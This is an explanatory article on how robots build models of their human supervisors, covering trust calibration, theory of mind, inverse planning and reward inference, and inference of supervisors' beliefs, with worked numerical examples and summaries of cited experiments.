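# How robots model their human supervisors, and whether those models can measure trust

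## Supervisors, theory of mind and calibrated trust

A supervisor model is a robot's internal representation of the person who oversees its work, which the robot uses to predict or explain what that person does. The supervisor can intervene in the work and is responsible for the result. Roboticists build these models so that robots can help people without waiting for orders. Some also hope the models could show whether a supervisor trusts a robot more or less than it deserves. The robots include drones, vehicles, mechanical arms and teams of machines.

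*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) uses data from 39 people who took part in a simulated surveillance mission. Each participant steered four drones with a joystick while also looking for threats in the images the drones sent back. The two tasks had separate displays, and the participant could see only one at a time. An automatic detector reported danger when it picked up a threat, but it sometimes missed threats or raised false alarms. The experimenters set its reliability at 70, 80 or 90 per cent. After each of 100 trials, the participant reported how reliable the drones seemed, how much they trusted the drones and how confident they felt.

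Suppose one of these people is busy with the joystick and the detector is silent. She can take the silence to mean there is no threat, or she can stop steering and look for herself. Her choice depends partly on whether she trusts the detector, and whether she should trust it depends on how good it is.

The detection half of her job comes close to what engineers call supervisory control. The encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* quotes Thomas Sheridan's strict definition, in which people program a computer from time to time and receive information from it continually, while the computer runs the control loop by itself. The joystick half is ordinary manual control, and it matters because it competes for her visual attention. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning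 from experience. A robot's supervisor intervenes by stopping, correcting or replacing what the robot is doing. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) lists chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban transit and deep-ocean robots among the systems people supervise this way, and notes that the operator's decisions can have very serious consequences.

### What a supervisor model contains

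A conventional robot keeps track of objects, positions and the effects of its movements. In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017), Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a robot in a team with people must also track each person's goals, preferences, intentions, beliefs about the task, capabilities, workload and emotions, as well as their expectations of the robot and trust in it. The robot must also predict how its actions will change these things.

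Their example is an imagined search of a damaged building, with a robot that nobody had built. The robot finds a heavy object across a hallway. Its model of its human partner includes what that person can lift, so it interrupts its own work to move the object. Later the person finds a victim. The model now includes the person's goal of getting a medical kit and the fact that the person doesn't know where one is, so the robot leaves its own kit along the route it expects the person to take. When the robot borrows equipment from another team, it doesn't tell its partner, because it estimates that the partner's workload is high. The example is useful because each part of the model changes a particular action, which is a fair test of whether that part belongs in the model.

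A model of the drone supervisor would hold the same kinds of entry. Her goal might be to clear the northern sector first. She may believe that a sector is clear when it is not. She can see one display at a time, and she may forbid flights over a certain road. She may be giving all her attention to the joystick. She trusts the detector to some degree. The drone's sensors can't measure any of this directly, so each entry is a hidden variable that the robot has to infer from its effects.

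Unlike most of the other entries, trust is about the robot. Estimating it requires a second-order model, which *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) defines as a robot's belief about a person's model of the robot. The drone's second-order model covers what the supervisor thinks it can do and will do next, while what she wants and what she thinks about the sector belong in a first-order model.

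A second-order model can start from an assumed initial belief and update it with whatever the person has presumably seen the robot do. Brooks and Szafir call this open-loop and point out that it requires knowing both the initial belief and what the person observed. It is easy to be wrong about what the person observed. In the drone case, if the detector misses a threat while the supervisor is steering and she never finds out, an open-loop model that counts the miss will wrongly lower its estimate of her trust.

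Brooks and Szafir proposed to use the person's actions as evidence instead. Their example is a person who must walk past a robotic arm that is putting objects into a box. Someone who expects the arm to stay near the box will cut close to it, and someone who thinks it may swing out will keep away. Let *m* stand for a model of the robot that the person might hold. The calculation is then:

P(*m* | actions) ∝ P(*m*) × the product, over all observed actions, of P(action | situation, *m*)

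P(action | situation, *m*) ∝ exp(*Q*)

Here *Q* is the total reward the person could expect from the action if the robot behaved as *m* predicts. The exponential makes better actions more likely without making worse ones impossible. In an invented example, the close path is worth 2 and the wide path 1 to a person who expects the arm to stay put, so that person takes the wide path with a probability of about 0.27. To a person who fears a swing, the close path is worth 0 and the wide path 1, so the probability rises to about 0.73. If both models were equally probable beforehand, one wide detour raises the probability of the fearful one from 0.5 to 0.73. But the person may have gone wide because their goal lay in that direction, so Brooks and Szafir estimate the goal and the model jointly, with the same Bayesian reasoning that other systems apply to goals alone.

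They tested the idea online with 102 people, who each moved a figure across a grid past a virtual robot. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for the participant's starting point or chased the participant. Before each set of trials, participants learned which strategy the robot would use and had to predict a move correctly before continuing, so the experimenters knew what model of the robot each person held. The participants' movements carried information about that model, though the inference was noisy. This is encouraging, but the calculation assumes that a person's view of the robot stays fixed during the encounter, and a supervisor's view of a fallible detector tends to change.

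### Theory of mind, from psychology to robots

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the human capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* (Gurney, Marsella and colleagues, 2021) credits the term to Premack and Woodruff in 1978 and traces much of the later evidence to the false-belief task that Wimmer and Perner published in 1983. In the best-known version, the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket has distinguished Sally's belief from the facts. Typically developing children show this capacity by about age five, according to *A Survey of Mental Modeling Techniques in Human–Robot Teaming* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2020).

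In 2002 Brian Scassellati proposed giving humanoid robots a theory of mind. He took Alan Leslie's and Simon Baron-Cohen's accounts of how it develops in children and asked what a robot would need to follow either one. He had built only the abilities to find faces and eyes and to tell animate things from inanimate ones.

Later surveys show that the field has grown mostly by replacing models of child development with mathematical ones. Tabrez and colleagues note that robots lack human intuition and have to approximate mental states with explicit formalisms. They sort these into first-order models, second-order models and shared models, which give both partners a common understanding of the task. Gurney and colleagues conclude that a theory of mind needs at least a way to infer others' beliefs from observation, a way to predict behaviour from those beliefs, and a way to handle beliefs about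 beliefs. A drone that infers from its supervisor's steering that she thinks a sector is clear, and predicts that she will move on, meets the first two requirements. It also needs the third to infer anything about her trust.

Few studies in this literature involve supervisors. Many of the systems covered in *A Review of Theory of Mind and Robotics* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2025) infer the goals of virtual agents in simple simulated worlds, or the false belief of another robot. Some of the trust research the review covers is about the robot's trust in people. In one experiment, a robot learned which human informants gave honest hints about a hidden sticker. This artificial trust, the robot's estimate of how far it can rely on a human, does not measure how far the human trusts the robot.

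### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to failure. Guo and Yang adopt this definition, as does much of this research. If the detector could never be wrong, or if its errors had no consequences, the question of trusting it would not come up.

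Lee and See defined trust as an attitude. Other researchers had defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the risky behaviour itself, but Lee and See objected that such definitions mix trust with the other influences on behaviour, such as workload and self-confidence. They adopted a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this chain, and reliance is the behaviour, which can be leaving the robot to act, watching it, or taking over. Trustworthiness is how reliable the robot actually is at the task, so it is not part of the chain.

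Suppose a detector is right 80 per cent of the time, and the supervisor's trust in it is on a scale from 0 to 1. Two false alarms in a row lower her trust to 0.4, and she wants to check every image. But steering has become difficult and she has no time to check, so she stays at the joystick and relies on the detector as much as before. In a quiet spell, she trusts the detector well enough but checks the images anyway because she has time. Then haze degrades the images and the detector's reliability drops to 70 per cent, but her trust and behaviour don't change. A robot that inferred her trust from her reliance would be wrong in the first two situations. In the third, it could not learn from her that its detector had become less reliable.

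Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013), in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*, give a starker case. A soldier might always let a robot attempt bomb disposal, however confident the soldier is of disarming the bomb by hand. The soldier sends the robot because the task is dangerous, so the decision is poor evidence of trust in the robot.

### Calibration as a signed gap

Trust calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness, or the process of bringing them into line. A robot that is to monitor it needs a number, and the natural one is a difference:

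gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

A designer also has to choose a tolerance, ε, for the gap between the supervisor's trust and the robot's reliability, measured as trust minus reliability. If the gap is above +ε, the supervisor overtrusts the robot, and if it is below −ε, she undertrusts it. In between, the robot should treat her trust as calibrated and not try to change it. If ε is 0.10 and a detector is right 80 per cent of the time, trust of 0.95 gives a gap of +0.15, which counts as overtrust, and trust of 0.40 gives a gap of −0.40, which counts as undertrust. At least one running system already acts on a signed gap of this kind.

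The band is needed because both terms are estimates. If a drone has been right on eight of ten known cases, its estimated reliability is 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.13. After a hundred cases at the same rate, the standard error falls to about 0.04. If the band were much narrower than the standard error, the drone would correct its supervisor in response to noise.

Subtraction also requires a common scale, which is harder to establish. A trust rating of 0.8 does not obviously mean that the person expects the detector to be right eight times in ten. Participants in the drone experiment gave separate answers for perceived reliability and trust, which would be odd if the two were the same quantity.

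A single average gap can mislead even if the scale is sound. Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. Someone who reports 0.8 for all three detectors has an average gap of zero, yet overtrusts the weakest by 0.10 and undertrusts the best by the same amount. Lee and See also describe functional specificity, which is how far trust distinguishes between a system's parts. A supervisor may be right to trust a drone's flight control but doubt its detector, and one overall figure for the drone hides this difference.

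Ososky and colleagues argue against aiming for as much trust as possible, because too much and too little trust both do damage. Too much leads to misuse, which is relying on a machine beyond what it can do, and too little leads to disuse, which is neglecting a machine that would have helped. Lee and See give real examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

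A robot does not have to be nearly perfect before a person can trust it appropriately. Ososky and colleagues cite a review in which ground robots in the field ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures, and they hold that such machines are still useful if they fail in ways that people can understand and predict. A supervisor who knows where a robot is weak can keep those parts of the job. She may even be right to hand over a part that the robot does badly, if she would do it worse. A machine's past performance also affects how people rate it. Ososky and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people whose diagnostic aid dropped from 100 to 80 per cent reliability rated it lower than people whose aid had been at 80 per cent all along, even though the two aids were by then equally reliable.

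### An experiment on overtrust

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) gave a vivid demonstration of overtrust by letting people watch a robot do a harmless task and then staging an emergency in which they might need it. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the set-up. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled there twice. The volunteer then filled in a survey and read an article behind a closed door while artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

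All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it guide badly a few minutes earlier. Robinette and colleagues then tried other failures in smaller exploratory runs. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had entered. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. That total appears to include the exploratory runs.

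It is uncertain whether this behaviour shows trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. The participants may have sensed that they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought that the experiment required it. If any of these is right, they relied on the robot without trusting it much. The participants were also evacuees following a guide, with no control over the robot or responsibility for it, so the result can be applied to supervisors only with caution.

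The finding complicates trust monitoring because it does not generalise even to similar tasks. Robinette (2015) had reported a significant loss of trust after a single robot failure in a navigation-guidance task, whereas bad guidance in the smoke left people's behaviour unchanged. A robot that predicted people's responses from its own record of failures alone would have been wrong in at least one of these settings.

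A program that monitors the gap while a supervisor works therefore has to infer how much she trusts the robot at that moment, given what she has seen it do and how she behaves. It also has to infer how reliable the robot is at the task under current conditions. In the drone experiment, the experimenters set the reliability, so it was known. A drone over real terrain has no known reliability figure, and its log doesn't record threats that its detector missed. If the drone estimates its reliability at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.80, and the supervisor's trust is also 0.95, the program will calculate a gap of zero when the true gap is 0.15.

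## Inferring what the supervisor wants done

When a supervisor stops a drone and sends it somewhere else, she may distrust it, or its program may have the wrong goal. A trust monitor that can't distinguish these two cases will record every correction of a wrong goal as a loss of trust. So a robot that infers trust from her actions also needs an estimate of what she wants done.

Robots usually infer what a supervisor wants through inverse planning. This reverses the ordinary planning problem of finding actions that would achieve a goal, by starting from the supervisor's actions and working out which goals would have made them sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed the idea as an account of how people understand one another, and roboticists use the same mathematics.

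### Running a planner backwards

Brooks and Szafir's calculation, in which a wide detour suggested that someone feared the robot arm, also works with goals in place of models of the robot. It assumes that people are likely, but not certain, to choose the action that serves them best. Researchers call this noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, and usually include a number, *β*, which Brooks and Szafir in effect set to 1:

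P(action | goal) ∝ exp(*β* × value of the action for that goal)

The value is the *Q* of the earlier formula, so in a maze where every step costs something until the walker arrives, a step has a high value if it leaves only a short way to go. Bayes' rule then works backwards, as before:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × the product, over all observed actions, of P(action | goal)

The number *β* sets how closely the person's actions follow their goal. At zero the person acts at random, and as *β* grows the person comes closer to choosing the best action every time. A low *β* can reflect a stiff joystick as well as a careless person. *β* also depends on the units of value, because doubling every value changes the predictions exactly as doubling *β* does.

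Suppose the drone supervisor is steering towards sector A or sector B, and the drone initially gives each a probability of 0.5. Each step towards A is worth 2 units more than a step towards B if A is her goal, and 2 units less if B is her goal. With *β* = 1, she steps towards A with a probability of 0.88 if A is her goal and 0.12 if B is. One observed step towards A therefore raises the probability that A is her goal from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98. With *β* = 0.2, the probabilities of stepping towards A are 0.60 and 0.40, so the probability that A is her goal reaches only 0.60 after one step and 0.69 after two. Each step multiplies the odds on A by exp(2*β*), so the drone would need ten steps at *β* = 0.2 to reach the 0.98 it reached after two steps at *β* = 1.

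### Whether people infer goals this way

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared the calculation with human judgement. Sixteen volunteers watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, and were told that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of them. When the animation paused along the way, they rated how likely each goal was. The wall in the middle of the maze was solid in some animations and had a gap in others.

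When the dot went around a wall instead of through a gap in it, volunteers rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, because a dot heading for B would have used the gap as a shortcut. They did so even at a moment when the dot's latest moves fitted both goals equally well. A rule that considers only the latest move can't reproduce this judgement, but inverse planning can because it considers the whole path.

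Baker and colleagues tested several versions of the model that allowed different kinds of goal. In the first experiment, a version in which the goal could change along the way had a correlation of 0.97 with the volunteers' ratings, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. The latest-move rule reached 0.96 because the dot was simply heading for its goal in most animations. In the second experiment, another 16 people judged afterwards what the dot had been aiming for earlier. The changing-goal version still reached 0.95, but the fixed-goal version reached only 0.57. In the third experiment, 23 people watched dots that kept passing through the same out-of-the-way spot, then predicted the dots' next route. Only a version with intermediate goals did well, with a correlation of 0.96.

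A drone's program would need both extensions, because supervisors change their minds and also make planned detours. The experiments also suggest that it is hard to choose one value of *β* for all cases. The best version of the model in each experiment fit best with a *β* of 2.0, 0.5 and 5.0 respectively, although the mazes were similar. The version with only one fixed goal could account for a detour only as noise, so it needed a low *β*.

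These correlations show that people infer goals much as the model does. They don't show that either can correctly infer a real person's goals, because the experimenters drew the paths and the dots had no goals. The volunteers also knew which goals were possible, at least in the first two experiments. Computing time is another problem for robots, because the program has to work out good plans for every goal on its list before it can compare them. Bianco and Ognibene (2019), in *Transferring Adaptive Theory of Mind to social robots*, judged a Bayesian model of this family too demanding to use directly while a robot is interacting with someone.

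### From goals to trade-offs

Much of what a supervisor wants is a matter of degree, such as how much battery a clearer picture is worth. A reward function expresses these trade-offs by giving a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers the function from behaviour. The engineer decides what form the function takes and leaves some parameters, *θ*, unknown. The algorithm then looks for the *θ* that makes the observed actions most probable:

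estimated *θ* = the *θ* that maximises the sum of log P(action | situation, *θ*)

The probability in this expression usually comes from the noisy-rationality formula. Bayesian versions of the method keep a probability for every possible *θ* instead of picking one. A robot could copy what the person did instead of inferring a reward function, but Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a reward function is also useful in places where nobody has given a demonstration.

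Suppose a supervisor has to route a drone past a village, and the detour takes three minutes longer than the direct route. Let *θ* be the number of minutes she would give up to avoid flying over the houses, so the detour is worth *θ* − 3 more to her than the direct route. If she takes the detour on four flights out of five, the best-fitting *θ* is the one that predicts a detour with a probability of 0.8. With *β* = 1, *θ* is about 4.4 minutes. With *β* = 0.2, the same choices give about 9.9 minutes, because someone who chooses more erratically would need a much stronger preference to take the detour that often. If the designer guesses *β*, the estimate of *θ* depends on that guess.

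If she had taken the detour every time, a larger *θ* would always fit better, and the designer would have to set a limit on *θ* or start from a prior. Sometimes several different reward functions fit the behaviour equally well. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by assuming that a single answer fits the data best.

### Corrections, interventions and silence

Supervisors spend more time correcting robots than demonstrating tasks to them, and the same formula can be applied to corrections by treating each one as a choice. If the supervisor replaces the drone's planned route with another, the program can treat the new route as the one she preferred and raise the probability of each *θ* that scores it higher than the old one. It should allow for the effort of making the correction, because people let small faults pass. If she only stops the drone, the program learns less,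 because she evidently preferred stopping to carrying on but has not shown what the drone should do instead.

A robot can misread a person's choice if it is wrong about what else they could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines this kind of error. In one example, a shopper can't properly judge the cheaper of two packages and picks the other. A robot that doesn't know about this difficulty infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, a robot infers the opposite of the person's true preference.

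For example, suppose the drone's supervisor wants it to fly as high as possible, but a local airspace limit leaves her a choice of 20, 30 or 40 metres, so she picks 40. If the drone's software doesn't include the limit and lists her options as 40, 80 and 120 metres, it will conclude that she wants the drone to fly low.

Leaving a plan alone is also a choice, provided that the supervisor has seen the plan. Suppose a drone is about to cross a road, and there is an even chance that she would mind. If she is watching, she would stop it with a probability of 0.9 if she minds and 0.1 if she doesn't, so her silence lowers the probability that she minds to 0.1. But if she looks at the drone's display only a fifth of the time, her silence is very weak evidence and lowers the probability only to 0.46. A robot that treats silence as approval even when the supervisor isn't looking will become more and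 more confident in plans that nobody has checked.

### Allowing for unknown goals and refused help

Many systems for human-robot collaboration assume that everything a person does serves a goal the robot knows about, and that the person will accept help whenever the robot offers it. *Toward Integrating Theory of Mind into Adaptive Decision-Making of Social Robots* (Görür, Rosman and colleagues, 2017) presents an architecture that makes neither assumption. In the paper's example, a robot notices someone looking at an object and offers to fetch it. The person may have looked at it for some other reason, or may want the object but not want the robot to touch it, for example because they distrust the robot and expect it to cause damage.

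For each action the person might be carrying out, the robot records whether the conditions for it hold, whether the person's visible activity is relevant to it, whether its effects have appeared, and whether the person has shown approval or disapproval of the robot. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state that changes from step to step, then classifies the action as not ready, ready, in progress, help needed, done or aborted. The estimates for all the actions go to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planner that chooses actions when part of the situation is hidden. Disapproval lowers the planner's score, so the robot should offer help only when it is very sure the person needs it.

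In one sample run, the conditions for an action don't hold and the person is doing something irrelevant, so the model classifies the action as not ready. The person then starts doing something relevant, and the classification changes to in progress. Two steps later the conditions still don't hold, so the model infers that the person needs help. The robot offers help, but the person shows disapproval and is no longer doing anything relevant. The model then classifies the action as aborted, and the robot concludes that the person never intended it. If the person had refused help but carried on, the action would have gone back to in progress, which the planner treats as a sign that the person wants to do it alone.

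This distinction would be useful in a supervisor model, because a refusal may be a sign of distrust if the person is carrying on with the task, but not if they never intended to do it. However, the architecture cannot tell distrust from a preference for doing the job oneself.

There is little evidence that the model works. Görür and colleagues used the model itself to generate 100 synthetic sequences of observations, and the hidden Markov model then recovered the states with 94 per cent accuracy. They present this only as a check that their early version is consistent. No person took part, and they assumed that the sensing would work. Bianco and Ognibene also object that the robot received its observations ready-made and could not look around for better evidence.

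### Goals that are not on the list

Görür and colleagues were right to worry about unknown goals, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the robot's list. If the supervisor is steering towards a charging station beyond sector A, and the drone's list contains only A and B, then after two steps the drone will assign a 98 per cent probability to A, even though A isn't her goal.

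Adding an entry for "something else" helps the robot recognise behaviour that fits none of the listed goals, but not an unlisted goal that lies in the same direction as a listed one. In an invented example, A and B each start with a probability of 0.45 and "something else" with 0.10, and a person with some other goal is equally likely to step either way. If the supervisor alternates between steps towards A and steps towards B, then with *β* = 1 the probability of "something else" rises to 0.60 after six steps. If she heads steadily for the charging station, which is unlisted but in the same direction as A, the probability of A rises to 0.92 after two steps.

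A wrong *β* can do similar damage even when the list is complete. Suppose the supervisor wants A but steers erratically, with a true *β* of 0.2, while the drone's software assumes it is 1. Her first two steps will both go towards B about 16 per cent of the time, and the drone will then assign a 98 per cent probability to the wrong sector. If her true *β* is 1 and the software assumes 0.2, she steers clearly but the drone is slow to respond.

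### Mistakes that look like preferences

Many human mistakes go in one direction, but noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, so that enough observations should average them out. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after losing sleep over it. An algorithm that doesn't account for the student underestimating the work might infer that the student likes losing sleep over a deadline and then missing it. More data would not help, because the student will probably underestimate the next paper too.

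Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the damage in simulation, since with real people nobody knows the true reward function and so nobody can check the answer. They began with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation for a perfectly rational planner:

value(situation) = the maximum, over actions, of the expected (reward + *γ* × value(next situation))

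They then changed one part at a time. Lowering *γ*, which sets how much the future counts, models a short-sighted person. Making the most likely outcomes even more likely models someone who overestimates their own control. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives the familiar Boltzmann model.

When the simulated person had a systematic bias and the robot's model treated them as merely noisy, the robot could end up with a worse estimate of what the person wanted than its initial guess. In one small grid, a short-sighted person walks to a modest reward nearby because a larger one is beyond their planning range. A robot using the noisy-rational model infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

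In the same simulations, the robot often did better with the right kind of bias in its model, even when the strength of the bias was wrong. A bias that the robot models correctly can also reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour does. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged into the same gap however much they valued speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about this preference. Short-sighted drivers who strongly valued speed went off the road to overtake, which revealed the preference. But learning from a bias in this way requires a precise model of it, and Chan and colleagues didn't test people.

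### How much a wrong model costs

No model of a person will be exactly right, and Hong and colleagues proved that even a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. When the possible actions form a continuous range, as with a joystick, they can take any assumed model and any set of observations and construct a "true" person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose reward function is very far from the one the robot infers. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the robot observed. A real person would have to behave oddly at one exact joystick angle and normally at the angles right beside it, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

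They also proved a more hopeful result for people whose behaviour changes smoothly with what they want:

expected squared error in *θ* ≤ (2/*c*) × average model error

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted action probabilities are from the real ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant *c* is large when even a small change in *θ* would make the observed actions much less probable. If actions provide little information about *θ*, *c* is small and the guarantee is weak. The smoothness condition rules out a person who comes to prefer vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can break this condition. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

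Hong and colleagues tested the result on the game Lunar Lander, in which the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad from how ten people flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed competent pilots would be liable to infer the wrong position. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then moved the robot's model in stages from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model improved, with no sudden jumps.

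This is better evidence than a simulation with an invented bias, but it comes from one game with one unknown number. The "human" was a pooled imitation of ten players, and each better model was made by blending in the right answer. A designer who doesn't have the right answer can't improve a supervisor model this way, and won't know how much error is left.

### Learning the mistakes from data

A robot could learn how its supervisor errs instead of being told. Shah and colleagues tested this idea. It is difficult because behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants without some assumption about how they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown in 2018 that any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable way of planning. For example, someone who skilfully pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it.

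Shah and colleagues therefore added assumptions. One was that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They combined it either with some tasks in which the robot already knows what the person wants, or with the assumption that the person plans fairly well. A neural network learned the style of planning, and the algorithm then searched for the rewards that would explain the behaviour. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator in small grid worlds, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and measured how much of the available reward a planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards:

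| How the robot models the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learns the planning style, with some goals known | 90% |
| Learns the planning style, assuming fairly good planning | 86% |
| Learns the planning style with no such starting point | 3% |

So learning helped, but only with an extra assumption to start from. The neural network also lost some reward because it only approximates planning. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planner recovered 98 per cent of the reward, while the version that learned from known goals recovered 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the gain from learning, but their detailed results are more favourable to learning. The exact planner did better than both learning methods with every biased demonstrator whose choices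 contained no random noise, but far worse with several whose choices were noisy, as real supervisors' choices are.

Supervisors sometimes say what they want. If the mission brief puts the northern sector first, the goal is known, and the way the supervisor steers the drone is evidence of the kinds of mistakes she makes. But the version that learned from known goals had 7,000 such tasks to learn from, many more than a single supervisor could provide. It also relied on the person planning the same way every time, and a supervisor may plan differently when she is overloaded than when she has time to think.

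## Inferring what the supervisor believes, can do and will not allow

A supervisor wants a medical kit from a storeroom with two doors. She sends a ground robot down the east corridor because the east door is nearer, but that door has closed since she last saw it. The robot knows the door is closed. If it assumes that she knows too, it will conclude that she probably wants it to inspect a leaking pipe, the only other thing of interest in the corridor.

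Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.8 that the supervisor wants the kit from the storeroom and 0.2 that she wants the pipe inspected. If she wants the pipe inspected, she would choose the east corridor with a probability of 0.9. If she wants the kit, that probability is 0.9 if she thinks the door is open and 0.1 if she knows it is closed. When she chooses the east corridor, a robot that assumes she knows the door is closed lowers the probability that she wants the kit from 0.8 to 0.31. A robot that starts with a 0.9 probability that she thinks the door is open lowers it only to 0.78, and raises the probability that she is wrong about the door to 0.97.

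The second robot infers the goal and the belief together:

P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(beliefs) × the product, over all observed actions, of P(action | goal, belief at the time)

The last term is the noisy-rationality formula, except that the value of an action depends on the world as the person believes it to be. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) made this change in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, extending their earlier account of goal inference to cover what a person wants, believes and has seen.

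*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) does the calculation by brute force. Its program lists every combination of a goal and a starting state of the world, gives each a weight, and multiplies the weight by the probability of each action as it happens. The list grows quickly, since ten objects that could each be in any of five places have almost ten million possible arrangements. The planner in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) instead keeps a separate set of probabilities for each object, which here takes only 50 numbers. If the person sees an object in a container, the planner moves the belief to that container. If they look somewhere and the object isn't there, the planner rules out that place.

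### A second map

The robot in the corridor needs some basis for the 90 per cent figure. If the supervisor watched on camera as the door closed, the figure should be near zero. So the robot needs a record of what she has seen, separate from its own record of how things are.

Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built such a record for a household robot with a camera. The robot keeps one map of objects for itself and one for the person, and both start out the same. It updates its own map whenever it sees an object. When it sees the person, it estimates the path they have walked since the last sighting, works out which objects they could have seen on the way, and copies those objects' positions from its own map to the person's. It estimates the person's gaze direction from their hips and shoulders, because head direction is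 hard to read from across a room.

The researchers tested this in a simulated house. A person went out, most of the objects moved while they were away, and the person then walked through the rooms with the robot following. Over that walk, which took about a minute, the robot misjudged where the person thought each object was by an average of 0.36 metres. Some of that error came from the simulator, which produced errors of up to 0.25 metres even when nothing had moved. Giving the robot perfect information about the objects and the person's movements did not reduce the error.

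The result is good, but the simulated person noticed everything in view and updated their beliefs by the same rule as the robot. A real supervisor can look straight at a display and miss what is on it. Kolb and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that nobody has collected data on what people in a home or workplace know about their surroundings. The usual way to find out is to pause the task and ask. The team ran the software on a real robot but measured its accuracy only in simulation.

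Once a robot has two maps, it can look for differences that matter. Kolb and colleagues had a language model choose which misplaced objects were relevant to what the person was about to do, such as cooking. With the prompt they preferred, 77 per cent of the chosen objects were relevant, but the model missed 59 per cent of the relevant ones. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) says nothing about a false belief until the belief stops the person from continuing the task. For example, if someone can't find an apple because it is now in the refrigerator, the robot fetches it. A drone supervisor might need an earlier warning, because nothing will stop her from moving on if she wrongly believes that a sector is clear.

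The robot can also be wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes these situations as disagreements between user and robot about the state of the world. That description is safer because the robot only compares its own map with the map it attributes to the user.

### Fog and swapped toys

*Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice when a robot takes their beliefs into account. Its model, Hierarchical Bayesian Theory of Mind, is for a virtual robot that tidies away a ball and a teddy bear. The user chooses which toy the robot should collect first.

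The model has three parts. One part tracks where the user thinks the toys are:

new belief ∝ P(what the user sees | world) × P(world | previous world, robot's action) × old belief

Another part learns to do the job, which it divides into collecting and delivering. It learns one plan for users who want the ball first and another for users who want the bear first. It trained for 10,000 rounds, and the toys changed places in half of them. The last part estimates the user's belief and preference at each step by comparing the robot's progress under the user's instructions with these plans.

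The researchers illustrated the inference with two cases they chose themselves. In both, the user asks for the ball, but the robot finds the bear and reports that someone has swapped the toys. One user tells the robot to try the other place, and the model infers that this user now believes in the swap. The other user tells the robot to pick up the toy in front of it anyway. The model infers that this user still believes the toy is the ball, and changes its estimate only when the user can see the robot holding the bear. This second inference is plausible, but a user who believed the robot and didn't mind which toy came first would give the same instruction.

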